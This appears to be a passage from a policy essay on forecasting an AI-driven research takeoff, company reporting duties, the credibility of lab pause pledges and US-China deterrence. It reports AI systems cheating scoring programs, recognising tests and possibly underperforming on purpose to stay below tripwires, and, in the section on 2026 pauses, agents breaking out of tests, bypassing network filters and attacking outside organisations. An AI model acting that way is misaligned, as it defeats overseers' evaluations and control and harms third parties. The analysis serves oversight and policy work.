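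A good record of forecasting capabilities still helps predict when AI will be able to do AI research. Measuring how much each new model contributes to that research also directly tests part of the feedback loop before the loop drives most progress.

### What planners can rely on and what would narrow the range

A government cannot responsibly plan around a single takeoff speed. On current evidence, full automation might bring a brief surge that fades as chips or unautomated tasks limit progress, or it might raise the pace of progress tenfold in less than two years. A takeoff that lasts only hours is much harder to argue for because training takes so long.

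Even if AI progress accelerated less than tenfold, it could still be more than most institutions could handle. Davidson and Houlden (2025) note in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the effective computing power used for AI development has grown about tenfold a year. Three years of progress in one year would therefore mean a thousandfold increase, and six years of progress would mean a millionfold increase. They cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and considerably more capable.

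The estimates also support each other less than independent ones would, because they share data and assumptions, and Parker Whitfill wrote or co-wrote three of the main papers. New measurements would help more than another model fitted to the same data. The table lists the most important unknowns and ways to reduce them. Most of these methods come from Ord, from Ho and Whitfill, or from Cunningham and colleagues.

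| Unknown | Why it matters | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How much a better model adds to research | It is the weakest link in the estimate of current feedback | Randomised trials in which some teams get a newer model |
| Whether labour can replace experiments | It could cut r to a third or less | Giving research teams different amounts of computing at random |
| How fast software has improved since 2024 | It changes the return to research | The computing power used to train recent models |
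| How companies divide research spending | It shows which inputs have been growing | Separate figures for staff, experiments and AI labour |
| Whether small experiments predict large results | It determines how much computing new ideas need | Testing the same algorithms in models of many sizes |
| How long each round takes | It could put a ceiling on the rate of progress | Company reports on the time between rounds of training |

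Some evidence about takeoff speed would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If most answered that doubling the staff alone would add almost no progress, the case for a computing bottleneck would be much stronger. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who already have to choose between hiring researchers and buying chips.

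Other tests need the companies' cooperation. Only a few organisations have enough chips to check whether an idea that works in a small model also works in one of the largest. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. If most past progress came from data, a software-driven explosion would be less likely, since AI researchers might not be able to produce good data for every field as quickly as they produce code.

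Companies have begun to publish more about how AI affects their research, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on one item on their wish list, which is how much companies spend on running AI systems that do research compared with what they spend on people and experiments. AI's share of this spending was probably small until coding agents became common. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting level, outsiders cannot tell whether that share rose from 0.001% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 10%.

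## Whether the start of a takeoff would be noticed in time

Better figures from the companies would improve forecasts, but governments would need them even more once a takeoff had begun. A tripwire works only if someone notices that AI has crossed it, and a government that has kept the option of slowing down needs to know when to use it. A sign of the takeoff has to appear early, be measured correctly, and reach the people who can act on it. In January 2026, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned that an extreme intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance. It also found that nearly all the evidence came from what companies chose to release.

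### Economic growth is a late sign

Governments already collect figures on economic growth, but Kokotajlo has argued that these could easily come too late. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster. AI raises world output only after many businesses have bought it and changed how they work. Someone could use AI to seize power, or an AI system could escape control, well before then.

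Kokotajlo cites colonial conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. He accepts that with AI, faster growth might come first. Christiano still expected this after the two discussed it, partly because companies may turn AI into products much faster than they did earlier inventions.

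The critics' evidence about slow adoption supports Kokotajlo here. If AI spreads about as slowly as electric motors did, growth figures will show little about recent developments in AI laboratories.

### What the proposed indicators miss

Signs from inside AI companies should appear earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators and describes the weaknesses of each. The table shows six of them.

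| Indicator | Possible sign of a takeoff | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI completes more of them | Tests leave out vague goals and coordination between projects, and answers may leak into training data |
| Computing power needed for a given score | It falls faster than before | Reaching 50% on a test could get cheaper while the best score stays at 75% |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | They rise | People may overrate a new tool, or stop counting a task once AI has taken it over |
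| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking of AI's work | The company's priorities may have changed |
| AI's part in major decisions | Managers adopt its recommendations with few changes | Researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Human work can become more valuable until AI can do nearly everything |

The number of human researchers could even rise as a takeoff approaches, rather than fall. Suppose AI does 90% of the research, but its work is held up until people do the rest. Each extra person then allows much more work to go ahead, so the company keeps hiring until shortly before it can do without people.

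The share of research that AI does seems a more direct measure, but AI also changes what research a company does, as a reader objected on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month and AI does ten of them. If AI then also runs 900 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with otherwise, its share rises from 10% to 91%, though the team may be learning only slightly faster.

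The pace of progress is closer to what governments need to know, but a change of pace takes time to confirm. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI dated the change using scores that ran into late 2025. If confirming the start of a takeoff took as long, a five-month takeoff would be over by then.

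Companies release models months apart, so a single unusually good model can look like a new trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives an example from Anthropic's own analysis. Progress became 1.9 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it changed with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out only two months after Opus 4.6.

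Other signs were just as ambiguous that spring. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, but mainly because of Anthropic, whose growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. The price of computing power might also have been rising. Better algorithms could explain such a rise, since they make each chip more useful, but higher prices alone would not show that AI had invented those algorithms.

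METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's "time horizon" is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Longer horizons show that AI is getting closer to automating research. But test tasks are tidier than real research, so even a horizon of several weeks would not show how far AI was from running a project of that length.

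### Readings from inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

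Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and they might misjudge work by similar models. A new model might also apply the scale differently from its predecessor, which could look like a change in the research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and the industry has no standard method. Outsiders could test the index by having people rate a sample of the same records and having one model rate both the February and August records.

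A rising index also doesn't prove that progress has accelerated. In September Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. Less than two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace had roughly doubled. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

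METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but its researchers disagreed on some points. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the journalists Chan and Huamani describe two ways METR could have overstated the acceleration. Anthropic's models might be improving faster only at well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest gain look larger.

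METR could see models that the public could not. According to Head Topics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by the time METR published. Employees who used the most capable one said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, around double the figure staff had given a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Anyone who tested only released models would have missed this increase.

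Even an accurate productivity figure would leave the pace of progress uncertain. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, the company estimated that AI would have to help about ten times as much to double the pace of progress, which would mean a gain of about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that progress would double if researchers effectively worked about five times as fast, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times. A tripwire based on staff productivity could therefore be set much too high or too low.

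### Tests that models can outgrow, cheat or recognise

METR has begun to run out of difficult tasks for its tests. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If the next model could work for 160 hours, the same tests might again show only "at least 16". The measure could therefore appear to level off just when AI was improving fastest.

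A different problem arises when a model cheats by getting a passing score without properly doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours when it counted cheated runs as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, the two figures are about 14 months of progress apart.

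Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in their paper on measurement that tests for misaligned behaviour may therefore make models look safer than they are. For example, if a model sabotaged 10% of its ordinary research tasks, but recognised 80% of tests and behaved well in those, it would sabotage only 2% of the test tasks. A model that recognised a test of its research ability could also do badly on purpose to stay below a tripwire.

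Companies can watch ordinary work instead, but people can read very little of it. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Each week, software flagged roughly 100,000 of their transcripts for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. The measurement paper proposes checking such systems by telling an AI to sabotage experiments in a controlled setting and counting how often the company catches it. This test would not show how often AI attempts sabotage without being told to.

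### What companies must report

A government can't use a measurement it never sees, however accurate it is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions to METR's assessment by saying that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a weaker one against sharing them with a regulator in confidence.

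Two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, impose duties of this kind, and both cover AI that large developers use internally. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has a code of practice on how makers of general-purpose models can comply with its AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
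|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks from internal use | Same | No equivalent publication rule discussed; regulators receive a general safety framework |
| Regular reports | Confidential summary of those risk assessments every quarter | Same | Detailed reports only for models that a company places on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | At any stage of a model's life |

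Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. But a company could double its pace of research without any incident, such as a breach, an injury or a model acting against instructions.

The quarterly summaries might not reveal the acceleration either. They cover the company's view of catastrophic risk, and neither law requires companies to report how much of their research AI does or how fast that research is progressing. Regulators don't get the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. The laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but they don't define "extensively".

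A second gap is that companies can change internal models without releasing them. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to matter, none triggers a new disclosure.

Regulators may also not know where to look. New York requires large developers to register every two years, while California has no register. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no equivalent protection. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act covers most internal systems, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. But for models that never reach the market, they expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework, so regulators would know little about what those models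 can do.

Bills in Congress would close some of these gaps. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This is close to a duty to report the start of a takeoff. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Fist and colleagues support legal duties to report incidents and risk management, but would keep disclosure of broader measures of automation voluntary.

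The measurement paper suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry averages. Averages would protect companies' secrets but could hide a takeoff at one company. If one of five equally weighted companies tripled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 40%.

### How far an indicator moves while people decide

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level of its published automation metrics that would trigger limits. Suppose a law set the trigger at 26% on Anthropic's index, required companies to report the index quarterly, and had officials test and review any company that crossed that level. In the worst case, a company would cross it the day after filing a report, and the next report would come 13 weeks later.

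The testing might then take four weeks. An outside review could take 11 weeks, the time METR spent examining Anthropic's data, and a decision another two. The table shows how far the index would move in the meantime under two assumptions. In the first, it keeps rising by 12.5 percentage points a quarter. In the second, it follows an S-shaped curve, common when people adopt a technology, in which growth speeds up and then levels off near 100%. On this curve, the ratio of AI-led work to all other work grows about sixfold each quarter. Both rates are averages for February to August, assuming the index started at 1%.

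| Event | Weeks since crossing | Index, straight line | Index, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company crosses the line | 0 | 26% | 26% |
| Next quarterly report | 13 | 39% | 67% |
| Testing ends | 17 | 42% | 78% |
| Outside review ends | 28 | 53% | 94% |
| Government decides | 30 | 55% | 95% |

Two readings are not enough to tell which curve is right, and even 95% on the index would not prove that a takeoff had begun. But under the S-shaped curve, the company would have changed completely between crossing the threshold and the officials' decision. Chan and colleagues give the 1% figure for March instead of February, and starting the curve from March would put the index at about 75% by the next quarterly report.

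How much time remains depends on how soon the danger follows the crossing. A government that decided in week 30 would have about 44 weeks left to act if the danger arrived after 17 months, and 22 weeks if it arrived after a year. If the danger arrived after five months, the decision would come eight weeks too late.

Most of this delay comes from waiting for the report and then starting a review from nothing. Evaluators already working inside the company could shorten both. If they checked the index every four weeks, tested for four weeks and left two weeks for a decision, the government could decide by week 10. Even if the danger came after five months, the government would have about 12 weeks left.

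The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would have about as much access to data and systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They would monitor metrics such as the index and report incidents. The government would gain the full 20 weeks only if the evaluators were also allowed to send it their findings without waiting for the company's approval. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but its agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published assessment.

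## Whether commitments hold when they become costly

Even if evaluators report in time that a company has crossed a tripwire, the company still has to do what it promised. It will probably give up more by stopping then than at any earlier point, because its research is speeding up and its rivals are close behind.

### Why a sensible promise can become unattractive

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere and the policy would cost nothing. But they can see that the government will prefer to protect houses once they are standing, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The government's aims haven't changed,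 but the policy that was best before people built is no longer best afterwards.

A laboratory's promise to stop can fail in the same way. Suppose two laboratories are close to automating their research. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if both continue, 18% if only one stops, and 5% if both stop to improve their safeguards. Each treats a percentage point of risk as a $10 billion loss. Stopping together costs each laboratory $20 billion in delayed sales. A laboratory that stops alone loses $100 billion of business to its rival. The table shows one laboratory's total loss in each case.

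| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stops | $70 billion | $280 billion |
| Laboratory continues | $80 billion | $200 billion |

On these invented figures, the laboratory would keep its promise if the rival stopped too. If the rival continued, breaking the promise would save $80 billion. The promise could still have been worth making, because it might have attracted careful researchers, reassured legislators or persuaded the rival to promise the same. But the laboratory would already have most of those benefits by the time it was supposed to stop.

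In this example, inspectors could solve the problem, because each laboratory only needs to know that the other has stopped. But if a laboratory could gain $150 billion by continuing alone, its loss in the bottom left of the table would fall to $30 billion. It would then continue whether or not its rival stopped, so inspection would achieve little without a penalty.

Thomas Schelling studied how people make such promises believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something he could be blackmailed for, so that the kidnapper can reveal it if the victim talks. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026)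 quotes Schelling's general point that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

A laboratory could bind itself by depositing money that it would forfeit if it continued development, or by letting an outsider control the power supply to its data centre. It could also build trust through a series of small pauses. Schelling observed that people often keep one bargain because they want to be able to make the next. That motive is weaker in a takeoff, because a laboratory that expects to be far ahead in five months may not think it will need another.

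### What became of the companies' pledges

In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not provide the safeguards the policy required. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version added a broader exception. If a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because its contribution to the risk would then be small.

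Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider the risks from its models intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise covered many of the main competitors, which should have made it easier to keep. But each company chose its own thresholds, nobody could penalise a company for breaking the promise, and several missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework.

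Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge in February 2026, in version 3 of its policy, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Governments had also done less to restrain AI than supporters of the early policies had hoped, so a company that paused could not count on a law to stop its rivals. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage over China.

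The newsletter Transformer called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The obvious criticism is that a pledge to pause is most valuable when competitors are close. A company with a comfortable lead can pause with little risk of losing it, so a promise that applies only then requires little of the company. Some safety researchers also think that the years spent designing company policies would have been better spent on laws that slow AI directly, such as liability for the harm it causes. Defenders of the policies reply that immediate pauses had even less political support, and that the habit of testing for dangers and matching protections to them has influenced both companies and legislation.

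One advantage of a weaker promise is that other people can plan around it. A government that had relied on the 2023 pledge might have discovered in the middle of a takeoff that Anthropic would not keep it.

Anthropic may also overstate how much ground a company would lose by pausing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. Suppose a rival makes half its progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops for two months, the rival catches up by only one month. A pause would do less to slow another American company that does most of its own research.

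In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further than promising to pause. It warned that a late race to AGI (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could leave no time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

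OpenAI has not invoked this clause, and it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough, is careful enough and has the right values. If companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate, one of them may soon meet the two-year condition. OpenAI could still say that the company was not careful enough to qualify.

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The same week, Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic over what he saw as its race with OpenAI, and said neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports both remarks and describes AI executives who increasingly want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint that the executives cannot safely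 exercise alone. The employees' July letter, which Clark reprinted, also describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly in response to accidents. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Later that month it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).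 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. (A training environment is a simulated task in which a model learns by trial and error.)

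The broadest pause came in September. An OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

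| Step | Reason | Earlier commitment | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Preparedness Framework, in part | OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, with its hacking abilities restricted |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack | No specific one cited | After two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
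| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Security and alignment work after the breaches | No specific one cited | After several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses work with its most capable models | Agents evading controls | No specific one cited | No end date when announced; depends on OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No specific one cited | No new release date when reported |

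Only the first step clearly involved a threshold the company had set beforehand. The framework calls for a halt at the critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI restricted only the work that fell short of its new controls. The companies appear to have decided on the other steps as events unfolded.

These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop while its rivals continue. In September OpenAI gave up a good deal of work, though no pledge required it to and it had no assurance that others would do the same. But it was responding to failures that had already embarrassed it. In a takeoff, a company might have to stop because of a danger that had not yet caused any visible harm. A company that pauses voluntarily can also resume whenever it chooses.

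Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently companies had basically said they would not slow down, and that he was encouraged when OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter. But in an informal poll he conducted, the audience expected a leading developer to have about three months' lead and to give up a third of it. If those expectations are roughly right, a company acting alone would slow down for about a month.

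A month would be enough to fix some security flaws or repeat some tests, but Kokotajlo thinks alignment requires far longer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and sometimes restart training with a different design. Some failures would also be hard to find, because a capable AI could hide them until it no longer needed to.

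### Whether a state would destroy the data centres

Schelling pointed out that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. A state that threatens to destroy a rival's data centres hopes never to do it. If the rival cheats anyway, the threat has already failed to deter, and the state must decide whether carrying it out is still worthwhile.

Plan A relies on such a threat: the United States and China can each destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapses. Tom Davidson argues in an article for Forethought that the country that was cheated would probably prefer to race than to carry out the threat. By the logic of nuclear deterrence, if the United States cheated, China would leave American data centres alone because it would expect to lose its own.

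Destroying the data centres would not help China win the race that followed. The United States could already have pulled ahead and copied its models and algorithms to safety. Both countries would then rely on the chips they had in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many of these as China. Before the destruction, by the plan's figures for 2040, the United States would have had less than twice as many chips as China.

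China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly replace what it had lost. Davidson concludes that the two countries would end up destroying most of the physical economy. Companies would lobby hard against this. He notes that Nvidia, the chipmaker, has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, when far less was at stake. Presidents also change, and a government that hesitated for a few days might act too late.

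The threat therefore becomes less believable as the deal succeeds. Suppose a government would sacrifice a fifth of its economy to stop a rival from building superintelligence. If the exposed data centres, factories and robots produce a tenth of its output in 2031, it can credibly threaten to trigger their destruction. The threat is no longer credible if they produce three-fifths of its output in 2036, even though the government fears the rival just as much.

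Kokotajlo agrees that the economic damage would be enormous and would grow, but he regards this as necessary because governments would threaten destruction over tariffs if it did little damage. He wants them to use it only against something they fear more than that damage, and to settle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy.

Kokotajlo also accepts that a government might not follow through on its commitment. In his example, a new president who is enthusiastic about AI lets American companies begin recursive self-improvement because alignment research has made real progress. Other countries doubt the companies' safety arguments but think things will probably turn out well, so they don't destroy anything. He considers this better than having no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the dangers, and countries that were truly terrified would have acted.

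This reply assumes that governments hold back mainly because the danger seems modest, but they might also hold back because acting would require too great a sacrifice, or because they have misjudged the danger. Kokotajlo says his greatest worry is that regulators will approve something that is in fact very dangerous. The threat could still deter an obvious attempt to seize world power, but it would be less effective against a risky project that looked respectable.

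Davidson suggests that governments could remove the temptation to hesitate by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detected a violation. A violator could no longer hope that governments would hold back, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone corrected it.

Patell and Guest describe a milder automatic penalty, the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025 and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The rule worked in the Security Council, but each government still had to decide whether to enforce the sanctions.

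### Sabotage and the promise not to attack

Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would require less sacrifice, since a state could delay a rival's project without destroying its own data centres. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who works at RAND, still finds the threat unconvincing. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war, or an obvious point at which to start one. He fears that both would watch each other with near paranoia and could attack by mistake.

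These objections apply mainly to large military strikes. A state could more easily carry out a cyberattack on a single training run. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. A sharp five-month takeoff might give states a clearer reason to act but leave them less time to confirm what was happening.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory and reaches a very different result. In a single-round game between the United States and China, each country does best by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. The result depends on the payoffs Root gives the two countries, and real sabotage could have worse consequences than those payoffs reflect. But if the result is right, a state could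 easily carry out a threat of sabotage but would struggle to convince its rival that it would refrain if the rival behaved well. The United States, for example, gains little by holding back its AI research if China will sabotage it anyway.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that they trust each other too little for such promises alone to be enough. He would add better intelligence, continued investment so that neither country falls decisively behind, and data centres that can survive an attack.

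Patell and Guest consider the promise that China might most want from the United States, which is to leave China alone even if the United States gained overwhelming power. If China expected the United States to threaten its survival with advanced AI, it might go to war first. To prevent this, the United States would have to show that it would keep the promise.

In their model, some gestures would not help even if they involved large losses. Let V be what an aggressive American government would gain by overpowering China, and m the loss it accepts to prove its good intentions. If it takes the loss immediately, it later gets V − m by attacking and −m by holding back, so attacking is better by V however large m is. If it loses m only when it attacks, it gets V − m by attacking and nothing by holding back, so it holds back only if m is at least V.

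Suppose V is $10 trillion. Spending $1 trillion on goodwill projects would not change what the United States wanted to do later. A $1 trillion deposit that it would lose by attacking would not change this either, because the deposit would have to be $10 trillion. Advanced AI could also make the country so rich that a deposit that looks huge today would become trivial. Even if China trusted the current president, it might not trust a successor, or the same president after a few months of overwhelming power.

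If the deposit were money, it would have to be returned at some point, and the United States could attack after that. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead. The United States could place them in a country it didn't control and use them remotely for as long as it behaved, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Plan A's American data centres in Mongolia could serve as this deposit. An aggressive superpower might try to take them back by force, but it would then have to attack two places at once.

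Ordinary political measures would offer weaker reassurance. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, and developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be enough, because China would not be certain that the United States could gain overwhelming power or would abuse it.

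For example, suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can confer such power, a 75% chance that the United States would get it first and a 50% chance that the United States would then attack. Together these give a 30% chance of an American attack. If China would start a war only when that chance exceeded 20%, American gestures would not need to remove all doubt to prevent one. Lowering the 50% estimate to 30% would bring the total down to 18%.

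### Audits, evaluators and the White House accord

Companies' promises face the same difficulty on a smaller scale, and three recent arrangements could make them firmer. The weakest is probably the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would suffer some embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. But several main competitors signed together, which could make each a little less afraid of being the only one to comply.

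The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would make it harder for either company to break a commitment unnoticed. They could see an acceleration as it happened, and if a company threw them out, that would be a warning. But they would work there with the company's permission and could not order it to stop.

Illinois's SB 315 would require audits by law, so a company could not end them by changing its mind. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #168*. An auditor can check whether a company is following its own policy, but a company that has weakened its policy can pass the audit and still do what it once promised not to do.

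Penalties would also have to be large enough to matter. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. In the example of the two laboratories, breaking the promise saved $80 billion, so $1 million fines would make no difference even if auditors caught every violation. A regulator that could order a laboratory to stop using its chips for research would be harder to ignore.

A law could also control how companies change their promises. SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. If the law instead required 90 days' notice before a weaker rule took effect, the old promise would remain in force for the first three months of a five-month takeoff, and legislators and rivals would have that time to respond.

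## What it costs to commit to the wrong strategy

A law that holds a company to an old promise for three months helps if the promise was sensible, but prolongs the mistake if it wasn't, perhaps for most of a fast takeoff. Some mistaken commitments only waste money, while others leave people worse off than if nobody had committed to anything. The clearest example is a pause that makes the eventual takeoff faster.

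### How a delay could speed up the takeoff

Overhang means unused chips or techniques that would allow a sudden jump in capability once a restraint ends. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off something similar, although nobody had been holding AI back. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text existed in digital form. AI companies could draw on both almost immediately. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

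Plan A could create a much larger overhang, because the United States and China would hold back software from about 2030 while they kept building data centres. The chips in those data centres would run the AI that the ceiling allowed, but if the deal collapsed, their owners could switch them all to automated research.

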